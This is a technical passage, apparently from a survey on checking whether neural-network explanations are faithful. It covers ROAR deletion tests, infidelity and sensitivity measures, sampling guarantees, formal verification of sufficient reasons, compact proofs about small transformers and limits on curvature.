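A deletion test takes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, replaces them with a neutral colour, and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly changes, the explanation has probably highlighted pixels that the network doesn't rely on. But a large fall is ambiguous, because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels and may misclassify them for that reason alone.

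In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because they were so unlike the images it was trained on.

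Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered data, and gives the ranking a good score if those networks have low accuracy. (DiffROAR, which Shah and colleagues used, is a variant.) Hooker and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels in three data sets and trained five networks for each version. The input gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better.

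ROAR shares DiffROAR's main weakness, which is that the new network may use different features from the original. Suppose two sensors, x₁ and x₂, always agree and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first, but when x₁ is deleted, the new network learns to use x₂ and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of deletion because redundancy can hide a feature's importance, but an unfaithful ranking that puts x₂ first gets the same score as the faithful one at every level.

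An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how far deletion tests with and without retraining can diverge. It has 16 features that share a strong disturbance, and only four of them carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other 12 first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Deleting features in this order quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

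But the best linear model for these data uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel the disturbance, like the suppressor variable in the brain imaging example. Deleting those features therefore worsens the original model's predictions, but a retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four informative features alone. The plain deletion test correctly showed that the original model relies on the uninformative features, and ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label.

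A heat map's shape can also improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) point out in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a map can't add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across data sets, methods and levels of deletion, although some of the differences were small. It also improved 78 of 81 scores in ROAD, a later test that removes pixels differently.

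On a data set of bird photographs, deleting half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, but deleting a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%, probably because solid patches remove more of an object than scattered pixels do. Neither deletion depends on the network. The same effect may partly explain the success of the two SmoothGrad variants, which Hooker and colleagues describe as appearing to remove whole objects.

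*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as in DiffROAR, so a precise map may get a worse score than it deserves. A good ROAR score is at most weak evidence that a map is faithful to the original network, though ROAR remains widely used.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose two measures that need no retraining. Let Φ(x) be the vector of scores for the input x, and let I be a random change to the input. The infidelity of the explanation is

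INFD = E[ (I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The term I · Φ(x) is the change in output that the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of these predictions. Users can estimate it by running the network on a sample of changed inputs.

An explanation's infidelity depends on the choice of input change I. Take the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is 0. If I is always 2, which takes x back to the baseline of 0, the output changes by 1. The gradient predicts no change and has an infidelity of 1, while a score of 0.5 predicts the change exactly. If I is always 0.1, the output doesn't change, so the gradient's prediction is exact and the score of 0.5 has an infidelity of 0.0025.

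Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With very small changes to one feature at a time, the input gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. If features are instead removed at random with suitable probabilities, the explanation with the lowest infidelity gives the Shapley values once each score is multiplied by its feature's value. Infidelity thus measures how badly an explanation predicts the effects of the chosen changes, but not whether those are the changes a reader should care about. Many natural choices, such as setting pixels to black, also produce unrealistic images. Because infidelity is an average, it can be low even if the explanation makes rare, large errors.

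The other measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most r:

SENS = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in an explanation across inputs close to the original. Sampling can only underestimate it, since the sample may miss the input where the explanation changes most. A high value doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the network's own behaviour may change just as abruptly. For example, the gradient of f(x) = |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and is correct on both sides. A low value proves even less, since an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible score, as Yeh and colleagues note.

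They find that a moderate amount of smoothing usually improves both measures. Using the two together is a reasonable way to choose how much to smooth, provided that the changes used to measure infidelity match the user's question.

### A misleading gradient that passes every test

Passing even all of these tests can mean little, as the leaking gradient that Shah and colleagues found on their ten-coordinate data shows. The trained network is much like f₁, the sum of the first five coordinates. Its gradient marks all five, although only one of them is non-zero in any given input.

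Random weights do not systematically favour the first five coordinates, so the gradient passes the weight test. Deleting the five highlighted coordinates leaves an input of zeros, from which neither the original network nor a retrained one can recover the label. The gradient therefore gets the best possible result in the deletion test and in ROAR at 50% deletion. Because f₁ is linear, I · Φ(x) equals f₁(x) − f₁(x − I) for every change I, so infidelity is zero. The gradient is the same everywhere, so max-sensitivity is also zero.

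The tests all worked correctly, since the gradient correctly describes how f₁ responds to changes and the tests check that or something weaker. Testing what readers usually conclude would require checking whether x₂ contributed to the output when only x₁ is non-zero.

### What a run of successes guarantees

None of these scores is an error rate. To get one, the user has to turn the explanation into a claim that is true or false for each input, such as "a 5% higher income would not lower this applicant's credit score". The user then draws n inputs at random and runs the network to check the claim for each one.

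If the claim is false for a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the claim holds for all 300 inputs sampled from a distribution, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of that distribution. If the failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

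This guarantee requires no theory of deep learning and holds for a network of any size, however trained, as long as the inputs are independent and the user chooses the claim before seeing them. If someone tests 20 explanations and reports one that passed, the limit for 300 inputs rises to about 2%, because each extra explanation is another chance to pass by luck.

The guarantee covers only the distribution the user sampled. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 has a hospital tag, and the claim is false for every tagged X-ray but true for all the others. The chance that 300 random X-rays include no tag is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the claim will probably pass. The resulting 1% limit on the failure rate is correct, since the actual rate is 0.1%. But if another hospital tags a fifth of its X-rays, the claim will fail there 20% of the time.

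Even without such a shift, the failures may not be spread evenly. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a claim that fails on 1% of inputs could be wrong about every patient who has it. Users can sample rare groups separately if they know which groups to look for, but they won't know this when the model uses a shortcut they don't suspect. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in a million for the whole population would take about three million inputs without a failure.

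### Certificates for a single explanation

Users can apply the same reasoning to many altered versions of one input. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, consider explanations that select some features and hide the rest, for example by keeping the highest-scoring parts of an image. If the selected features are enough for the prediction, revealing a few more shouldn't change it. In one example, an image classifier still labels a photograph "loggerhead turtle" when it sees only the parts LIME selected, but switches to "coral reef" when three more parts are revealed.

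Their method estimates the stability rate, which is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the predicted class unchanged:

1. Choose r and count the possible additions of each size from 0 to r.
2. Pick a size k at random, with a probability proportional to the number of additions of that size.
3. Reveal k of the hidden features at random and run the network.
4. Record whether the predicted class is the same as with the original selection alone.
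5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times and calculate the share of unchanged predictions.

Steps 2 and 3 make every possible addition equally likely. The estimate is within ε of the true stability rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes 738 runs of the network. Far fewer runs are needed for a given precision if no prediction changes. If N ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) runs all leave the prediction unchanged, then at most a share ε of the additions can change it, with confidence 1 − δ. Establishing a limit of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs, which agrees with the 3/n rule.

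Jin and colleagues describe this second result as certifying "hard stability", which normally means that no addition changes the prediction, but the theorem guarantees less. Suppose an image has 64 patches, the explanation selects 16 of them, and r = 3. Up to 184 of the 18,473 possible additions could then change the prediction without exceeding the 1% limit. If the prediction changes only when two particular patches are both added, 299 runs will miss this about 47% of the time.

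The certificate also does not show that the selection is a good explanation. A selection of all the features is perfectly stable, because there is nothing left to add. The method compares each prediction with the one for the selected features alone, so a selection that the network classifies as a coral reef could be very stable even if the network classifies the full image as a turtle. The user has to check separately that those two predictions agree. The test that Azzolin and colleagues used on graph networks also adds parts back to an explanation, but it rejects the explanation as soon as one addition changes the answer.

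Jin and colleagues discuss an earlier method that could guarantee hard stability, but only for a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over many randomly masked inputs. Strong smoothing lowers accuracy, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the original network. The sampling method avoids both problems but gives a weaker guarantee.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, make a similar trade for heat maps. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times and record how often each pixel is among the top K% of scores. If a pixel is on the same side of that cutoff with a probability above τ, they certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise they leave it undecided. The certified label can't change under any change to the image shorter than

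R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.17.

Unlike the 3/n bound, this guarantee covers every image within the radius. Sampling is enough because a small shift in the centre of a Gaussian can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. The only remaining error comes from sampling, and the user can make it as small as desired. However, the method guarantees only that the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels is stable, which even a constant map would be. Anani and colleagues assess faithfulness with a separate deletion test, which has no such guarantee.

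### Auditing without access to the network

All these methods require someone to run the network on inputs of their choice. A rejected job applicant, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, can't do that. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such outsiders could find out.

In their framework, a local explanation for x is a pair (R_x, g_x). R_x is a region around x, and g_x is a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the network f in that region. For an anchor, R_x is the set of inputs that satisfy its rule, and g_x always gives the same answer. For a gradient, R_x is a small ball and g_x is linear. SHAP doesn't fit this framework because it isn't clear which region its scores describe.

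The auditor gets n random inputs, along with the network's decision on each and the explanation of that decision, but can't query the network further. An explanation's local loss is the share of realistic inputs in R_x on which g_x and f disagree. The auditor must estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a threshold γ.

To check one explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that happen to lie in its region. Let λ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million and the auditor has data on 10,000 applicants, the expected number of them in that region is only 0.01. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing procedure there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which it gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time, if

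n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the number of inputs required therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't help, because the proof uses classifiers for which a few inputs per region give no information about the answer. The paper also gives a procedure that works with a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, so an audit is feasible when regions are large.

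In high dimensions, the region where an explanation is accurate can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the middle sphere is one class and the inner and outer spheres are the other. A flat boundary can separate the curved layers only within a tiny patch. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere applies within a ball, either it is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in that ball or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. That limit is one input in 19,683 for d = 10 and about one in 1.2 billion for d = 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similarly small regions for heat maps of photographs, since a map for one image would hardly help to classify another, but they don't measure this.

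The theorem concerns the worst case, so some audits could succeed with less data. It also matters less when developers are looking for accidental failures, because they can run the network at will.

Heat maps usually come without a stated region, and disclosing one would make the map a testable claim. But the auditor in this framework already sees every region, so disclosure alone doesn't remove the lower bound. Disclosure helps a lot if the auditor can also query the network, because the auditor can then draw 300 inputs from each explanation's region and compare g_x with f. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all pass, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of explanations have a local loss above 1%. This takes 90,000 queries, whatever the dimension.

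It is hard to draw realistic inputs from a region that contains almost no real data. The auditor would probably have to generate artificial ones, for instance by adding noise to x, and the guarantee would then cover the artificial distribution instead of the real one. A proof that g_x agrees with f on every input in the region wouldn't depend on the choice of distribution. In the final version of their paper, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe work on explanations with such proofs as complementary to their own.

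## Formal proofs about a single trained network

A mathematical proof about a trained network's weights can cover every input in a stated range, including rare ones that random sampling misses. Like any certificate, it needs no theory of training. But these proofs take a lot of computation, and the claims researchers can prove are often not the ones readers of an explanation care about.

### Features that settle a prediction

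A set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction if holding them at their current values guarantees the predicted class, however the other features vary within a stated range. Unlike a heat map, a proposed sufficient reason is either correct or incorrect.

Take a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 that predicts "positive" whenever f is above zero:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2x₂) − ReLU(x₃) − 0.5

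At the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), f is 1.7. To find out whether x₁ alone is a sufficient reason, we hold it at 1 and let x₂ and x₃ take any values from 0 to 1:

- x₁ − 0.2x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1, so the first term lies between 2.4 and 3.
- ReLU(x₃) lies between 0 and 1.
- f therefore lies between 2.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.9 and 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5.

With x₁ fixed, f is positive whatever values the other two features take, so x₁ is sufficient. These three lines cover infinitely many inputs. The other two features aren't sufficient even together, because f becomes negative if x₁ drops to 0.

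Proofs like this are most useful for showing that something does not matter. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases and an explanation that mentions only the patient's lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation hides a bias. A proof that the lesions are a sufficient reason, over a range that includes all skin tones, would rule out such a bias for that patient.

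The remaining features can still affect the score. In the example, x₂ and x₃ can move f anywhere between 0.9 and 2.5. A sufficient reason guarantees only the class, so someone who cares about the score needs a different claim, such as a limit on how much the score can change.

### Searching with a verifier

The calculation above is called interval propagation. The range it gives is never too narrow, but it can be too wide, because the method ignores the fact that two terms may depend on the same feature. Consider

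g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

with x₁ = 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts g between 0 and 2. In fact g is exactly 1 for every x₂.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim or find a counterexample. A complete verifier always succeeds if it has enough time, for instance by splitting the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. An incomplete verifier, which relies on bounds such as intervals, is faster but sometimes fails to find either a proof or a counterexample. Any proof it does find is just as valid as one from a complete verifier.

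The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one. To find a smaller one, researchers use a simple search:

1. Start with every feature held fixed.
2. Release one feature, so that it can vary together with those already released.
3. Run the verifier. If the class can't change, leave the feature released. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

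The search needs only one pass through the features. Releasing more features can only make it easier to change the class, so a feature that the search had to fix again is still needed at the end. The result is therefore minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it. In the example, the search can release x₃ and x₂, but when it releases x₁, the verifier finds a counterexample such as (0, 0.5, 0.5). Wu and colleagues point out that these counterexamples are also useful, since each one shows how the prediction could have been different.

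If the verifier is incomplete, the search fixes every feature the verifier can't decide about. The explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Wu and colleagues' explanations for images of handwritten digits averaged 181 of 784 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an incomplete one.

A minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example with three features in which the first two form a minimal reason, although the third is sufficient on its own. The order in which the search releases the features determines which reason it finds. Wu and colleagues first release the features that affect the output least, which gave smaller explanations than a random order (181 pixels instead of 294 on the digits).

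Bassan and Katz bound how much larger a minimal reason can be than the smallest one. They look for features that can change the class on their own, which must be in every sufficient reason. They also look for pairs of features that can change the class together, since every sufficient reason must contain at least one of each pair. If these conditions require at least five features and the search has found a reason with seven, that reason is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest. They tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, using the 100 images in each data set that the network was least confident about. After an hour, this bound averaged 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for pictures of clothing.

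### How large the networks can be

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by replacing the network with a smaller one. Suppose 50 sigmoid units each output between 0.99 and 1 on the inputs in question, and each feeds into the next layer with a weight of 0.1. Their joint contribution is between 4.95 and 5, so the smaller network can use this interval instead of the 50 units. The smaller network's output range always contains the original network's output, so any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

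The reverse isn't true, since the small network's intervals may be too wide. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program tries it on the original network. If it works there too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the program restores some of the merged units and tries again. On traffic signs, this reduced the average time per explanation from about 6.5 hours to 2.8.

| Work and data | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Average time per explanation |
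|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, digits | Small, fully connected | 5% | 175 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, traffic signs | Small, convolutional | 0.5% | 854 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, digits | 50,960 ReLUs, incomplete verifier | 3% | 1,841 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, traffic signs | 106,416 ReLUs, incomplete verifier | 3% | 8,770 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, digits | 1,400 hidden units | 1% | 122 seconds |
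| Bassan and colleagues, small photographs | Convolutional | 0.1% | 1,181 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, traffic signs | Convolutional | 1% | 10,235 seconds |

The hardware, verifiers and allowed changes differ between rows, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But they show that the method takes minutes or hours for images of about a thousand pixels. On the network with 106,416 ReLUs, each check took 8.5 seconds, and the search needs one check per pixel. At that rate, a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would take about five days, even if the checks took no longer on a larger network.

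Bassan and Katz also tried releasing groups of neighbouring pixels together. Every search then finished within the hour. The explanations were easier to read but larger, because one important pixel keeps its whole group in the explanation.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so even 40 units have about a trillion possible combinations. A counterexample is easy to check, but proving that none exists may require ruling out a large share of these combinations. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder, because the number of possible sets of features doubles with each added feature.

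These are worst-case results, and verifiers have improved in practice. According to Bassan's lecture slides, *Formal XAI*, they could handle networks of fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million by 2023–2025, but still not the most capable networks. Those figures are for verification in general, such as proving that small changes to an image don't change its class, and a minimal explanation takes many such proofs. Researchers are still working on the search for minimal explanations, for example in *FAME* (2026), but a proven explanation of a large language model's answer is unlikely soon.

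### Which changes the proof allows

A sufficient reason also depends on how much the other features may vary. If x₂ in the first example could go up to 3 instead of 1, x₁ would no longer be sufficient, because f could fall to 3 · 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3. If instead each feature may move by at most 0.3 from (1, 0.5, 0.5), f can't fall below 0.32 even if all three features vary, so the empty set is a sufficient reason, although it explains nothing.

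The same thing happens with images. For a handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that the network's answer couldn't change even if every pixel varied by up to 1%, so no pixel had to stay fixed. A small increase in the allowed range can also make the explanation much larger. In one experiment by Bassan and colleagues, the average explanation of a digit grew from 59 pixels to 219 when the allowed change went from 0.7% to 1.2%, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

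Changes of 1% are too small to see, so the proof only covers backgrounds that look the same as the original. If an explanation of a traffic sign leaves out the trees in the background, a reader will probably assume that the network would give the same answer with a different background, which the proof doesn't show. A pixel may also be in the explanation only because an invisible pattern of changes that includes it would change the network's answer. This is useful to know for security, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture the network normally relies on.

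Bassan and Katz avoid this problem by allowing every possible value, but this brings in unrealistic images, such as digits covered in arbitrary patterns of white pixels. The explanation must hold for these images too, so it may have to include pixels that would never matter in practice.

The leaking function f₁ that Shah and colleagues studied shows how much depends on the range. It is the sum of the first five coordinates, and for the input with x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, the network predicts "positive" because the sum is 1. The minimal sufficient reasons are as follows:

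| Allowed inputs | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| Each coordinate moves by at most 0.1 | The empty set |
| Each coordinate moves by at most 0.22 | Any one of the five coordinates |
| Each coordinate moves by at most 1 | All five coordinates together |
| Realistic inputs, with one non-zero coordinate | x₁ alone |

In the second row, changing all five coordinates together could lower the sum by 1.1, but changing any four could lower it by only 0.88. Fixing any one coordinate is therefore enough to guarantee the prediction, so "x₂ is a sufficient reason" is a proven, minimal explanation. A reader would wrongly conclude that x₂ produced the prediction, the same mistake they can make with the leaking gradient. Releasing the coordinates with the least effect first would leave x₁ fixed here, but the proof doesn't depend on the order and is equally valid for x₂.

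The last row gives the answer most readers want, but proving it requires an exact description of the realistic inputs, which is available for these data but not for photographs.

Even with a sensible range, a sufficient reason can be hard to use. On traffic signs, the average explanation that Wu and colleagues found had 357 of 1,024 pixels. Their explanations of handwritten digits include many black background pixels, which surprises people who expect only the strokes. These pixels matter because turning them white could change a 2 into a 0 or a 3. A list of pixels doesn't show this by itself, although the counterexamples help.

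Anchors are much faster to compute but come without proofs. When Bassan and colleagues checked some, only 25% of those for digits were sufficient without exception, as were 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs. The others may still have met their own standard, which allows exceptions, but a user who needs a claim that always holds can't rely on anchors.

### Limits on the gradient

Interval propagation also works for derivatives. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) use it to bound the input gradient over a range of inputs. They first run the intervals forward through the network to get a range for each unit's input. A ReLU's slope is 1 if that range is entirely above zero, 0 if it is entirely below, and otherwise could be anything from 0 to 1. They then run these slopes backward through the weights to get a lower and an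 upper limit for each entry of the gradient. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network.

These limits can answer the question that attributions failed to answer in the impossibility theorems. The credit-score function was

f_b(x) = (11/9) · ReLU(x) − (20/9) · ReLU(x − 0.9)

For incomes between 0.95 and 1.05, both units are active, so the slope is exactly 11/9 − 20/9 = −1. This proves that a small rise in income lowers the applicant's score. For incomes between 0.5 and 1.5, the second unit may be active or inactive, so the slope lies between −1 and 11/9. The sign is uncertain because the score rises in part of that range and falls in the rest.

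More generally, if the output's derivative with respect to a feature stays between l and u throughout the range, raising that feature by t changes the output by at least l·t and at most u·t. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't rule out such bounds, because it applies to users who see only the attribution, not the weights.

Wicker and colleagues instead want to prove that nobody can change an explanation much by slightly altering the input or the weights. They check that the gap between the two limits is small for every feature. But a robust explanation can still mislead. For example, the logit z₁ = x₁ + 5x₂ from the classifier with a shared term has the same gradient everywhere, so it would get a perfect certificate even though x₂ has no effect on the probabilities.

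The limits can also be too wide to be useful. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1. But if x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, either unit could be active, and the interval method gives limits of 0 and 2 on the slope. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, so Wicker and colleagues also train networks in a way that keeps the limits narrow. For a network that someone else has already trained, the calculation takes little computing power, but it may not prove anything of interest.

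### Circuits with guarantees

Verifiers can also check claims about a network's internal parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits with two kinds of guarantee, one covering a continuous range of inputs and the other a continuous range of replacement activations for the parts outside the circuit.

The second guarantee makes a big difference in the small XOR network discussed earlier, which computes

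y = a₁ − 2a₂ + b₁ + b₂

The circuit a₁, a₂ gets every answer right if we replace b₁ and b₂ with zeros. But b₁ + b₂ is sometimes 1 on ordinary inputs. If we allow that value when the correct answer is "false", y is 0 + 1 = 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the answer is wrong. The circuit b₁, b₂ fails for the same reason, and only the complete network passes.

The stricter test shows that both halves affect the output, which deleting the rest of the network had hidden. But a circuit that passes this test can be too large to simplify anything, as it is here. Someone who needs a short explanation may prefer the weaker guarantee, provided readers know which values replaced the missing parts.

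The central idea of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is circuit monotonicity, which means that adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The corresponding property always holds for sufficient reasons, which is why one pass through the features is enough, but it can fail for circuits. Suppose a network's output is y = a + c − d, where a is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and c and d are both always 5. If missing parts are replaced with zeros, a alone is a perfect circuit, but a and c together always give "true", and a and d together always give "false". A search that starts with all three parts and removes one at a time can't remove any of them, so it never reaches the circuit containing only a.

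This problem disappears if a circuit has to work for every value that the missing parts could take. Adding a part back restores its real value, which the guarantee already covers. This is one way that guarantees about replacement values are connected to guarantees about minimality.

According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, these guarantees are substantially stronger than those from the sampling methods researchers normally use to find circuits. They still depend on verifiers, so they have similar limits on size. A circuit with constants in place of the missing parts is itself a network, so proving something about all its inputs is as hard as verifying any other network of that kind.

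### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A proof can also test how well researchers understand a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would always provide a proof, but that takes too long for most tasks. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to shorten the proof by treating many inputs as one case.

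They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences. Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions.

The researchers examined one of the networks and concluded that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If a sequence contains one 10 and three 9s, the 10 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, so the network outputs 10. Measurements on the other networks agreed with this account.

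A first shortcut relies on attention taking an average. To show that the network is right on the sequence 10, 7, 25, 3, it is enough to check simpler sequences that have the same largest number and the same last number, but contain at most one other number. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original sequence, which mixes them. This cuts the calculation by a factor of about four million.

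Even shorter proofs use the explanation of the attention head. In the matrix that determines how much attention each number gets, one component, which represents the size of the number, is about 600 times as large as the next. A proof can therefore use that component's exact effect and a worst-case bound for the rest.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
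| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from the last number to the output, with a crude bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All these guarantees are correct, including the last one, which is useless. An inaccurate account of the network leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves out. This is an advantage over tests in which a misleading explanation can score well.

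It also suggests a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning any account of a network's mechanism into a program that calculates such a guarantee, then judging the account by how strong the guarantee is and how little computation the program uses. Both criteria are necessary, since running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the grade tracks faithfulness. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks where the main component of the attention matrix was more dominant and the simplified account therefore left out less.

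However, their theorem is about the networks' accuracy, so it confirms the explanation only indirectly. Someone could conceivably find an equally short and strong proof based on a different explanation. The proofs also required a lot of expert work on a very simple task, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights into the networks. The transformers had only one layer and no MLPs, which do much of the computation in ordinary language models.

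### Errors without a pattern

The most serious obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Any simplified account leaves small errors that look like noise. A proof has to assume these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they normally cancel out.

Suppose an explanation has 100 parts, each with an error of up to 0.01, and the answer changes if the total error exceeds 0.5. If the errors have random signs, their sum is typically around 0.1 and is extremely unlikely to exceed 0.5. But a proof must cover the worst case, where the sum is 1, so it fails. The problem gets worse when one part multiplies the errors of another. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately instead of simplifying their product, the guaranteed limit on the error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

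They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a large network might have no short proof of its accuracy even if researchers understood it as fully as possible.

One option is to accept something weaker than a proof. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat two quantities as independent unless there is a specific reason to think they are related. For the 100 errors, this gives an estimate of about 0.1 instead of a limit of 1. The estimate has to change if someone discovers that half of the errors always have the same sign, whereas a correct proof never needs revision.

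Physicists and mathematicians often reason like this informally. It is hard to find general rules that accept the good arguments and reject the bad ones, because people could get almost any estimate by choosing which relationships to mention. Christiano and colleagues (2022) listed properties that such rules should have, found that no existing candidate had all of them, and presented the search for one that does as an open problem. In 2024, Gross and colleagues still mentioned heuristic guarantees only as a possible direction for future work.

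The assumption of independence also needs particular care when applied to explanations. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same loss, so errors that look random to a researcher may well be related. A heuristic argument that overlooks such a relationship could support a misleading explanation of the accidental kind. The argument wouldn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, but it would probably still be better evidence than a convincing heat map, because other people could inspect its assumptions and look for the missing relationship.

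## Network properties that make explanations informative

Proving explanations correct one input at a time is slow, even for small networks. But some network properties make a type of explanation reliable for all inputs, or at least for most realistic ones. Developers can check a trained network for such a property or train the network to have it.

### Limits on curvature

Suppose the input gradient changes at a rate of at most β, so that for all inputs x and y

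‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

The gradient predicts that changing the input by u changes the output by ∇f(x) · u. A fraction t of the way from x to x + u, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most βt‖u‖. Adding up these differences along the way gives

|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · u| ≤ ∫₀¹ βt‖u‖² dt = (β/2)‖u‖²

Within a distance r, the prediction is therefore wrong by at most (β/2)r². With β = 4, this limit is 0.02 at r = 0.1 and 2 at r = 1. If the output is a probability, the limit is useful at r = 0.1 but worthless at r = 1, where it exceeds the output's whole range.

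The same limit makes it possible to answer the loan applicant's question from the slope. If the slope for income is 1 and β = 4, raising income by t raises the score by at least t − 2t², which is positive for every t between 0 and 0.5. But low curvature doesn't make other attributions reliable for this question. Bilodeau and colleagues studied functions of the form ax² − x. When a = 1, the gradient changes at a rate of only 2 and the slope at x = 1 is +1, yet a complete attribution gives x a score of −0.64 there.

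For images, β has to be very small. A 224 by 224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.01 is a step of length 3.9. To keep the error below 0.1 for such an invisible change, β must be at most about 0.013.

A ReLU network usually has no finite β, because its gradient has jumps. Replacing ReLU with a smooth version such as

softplus(z) = (1/b) ln(1 + exp(bz))

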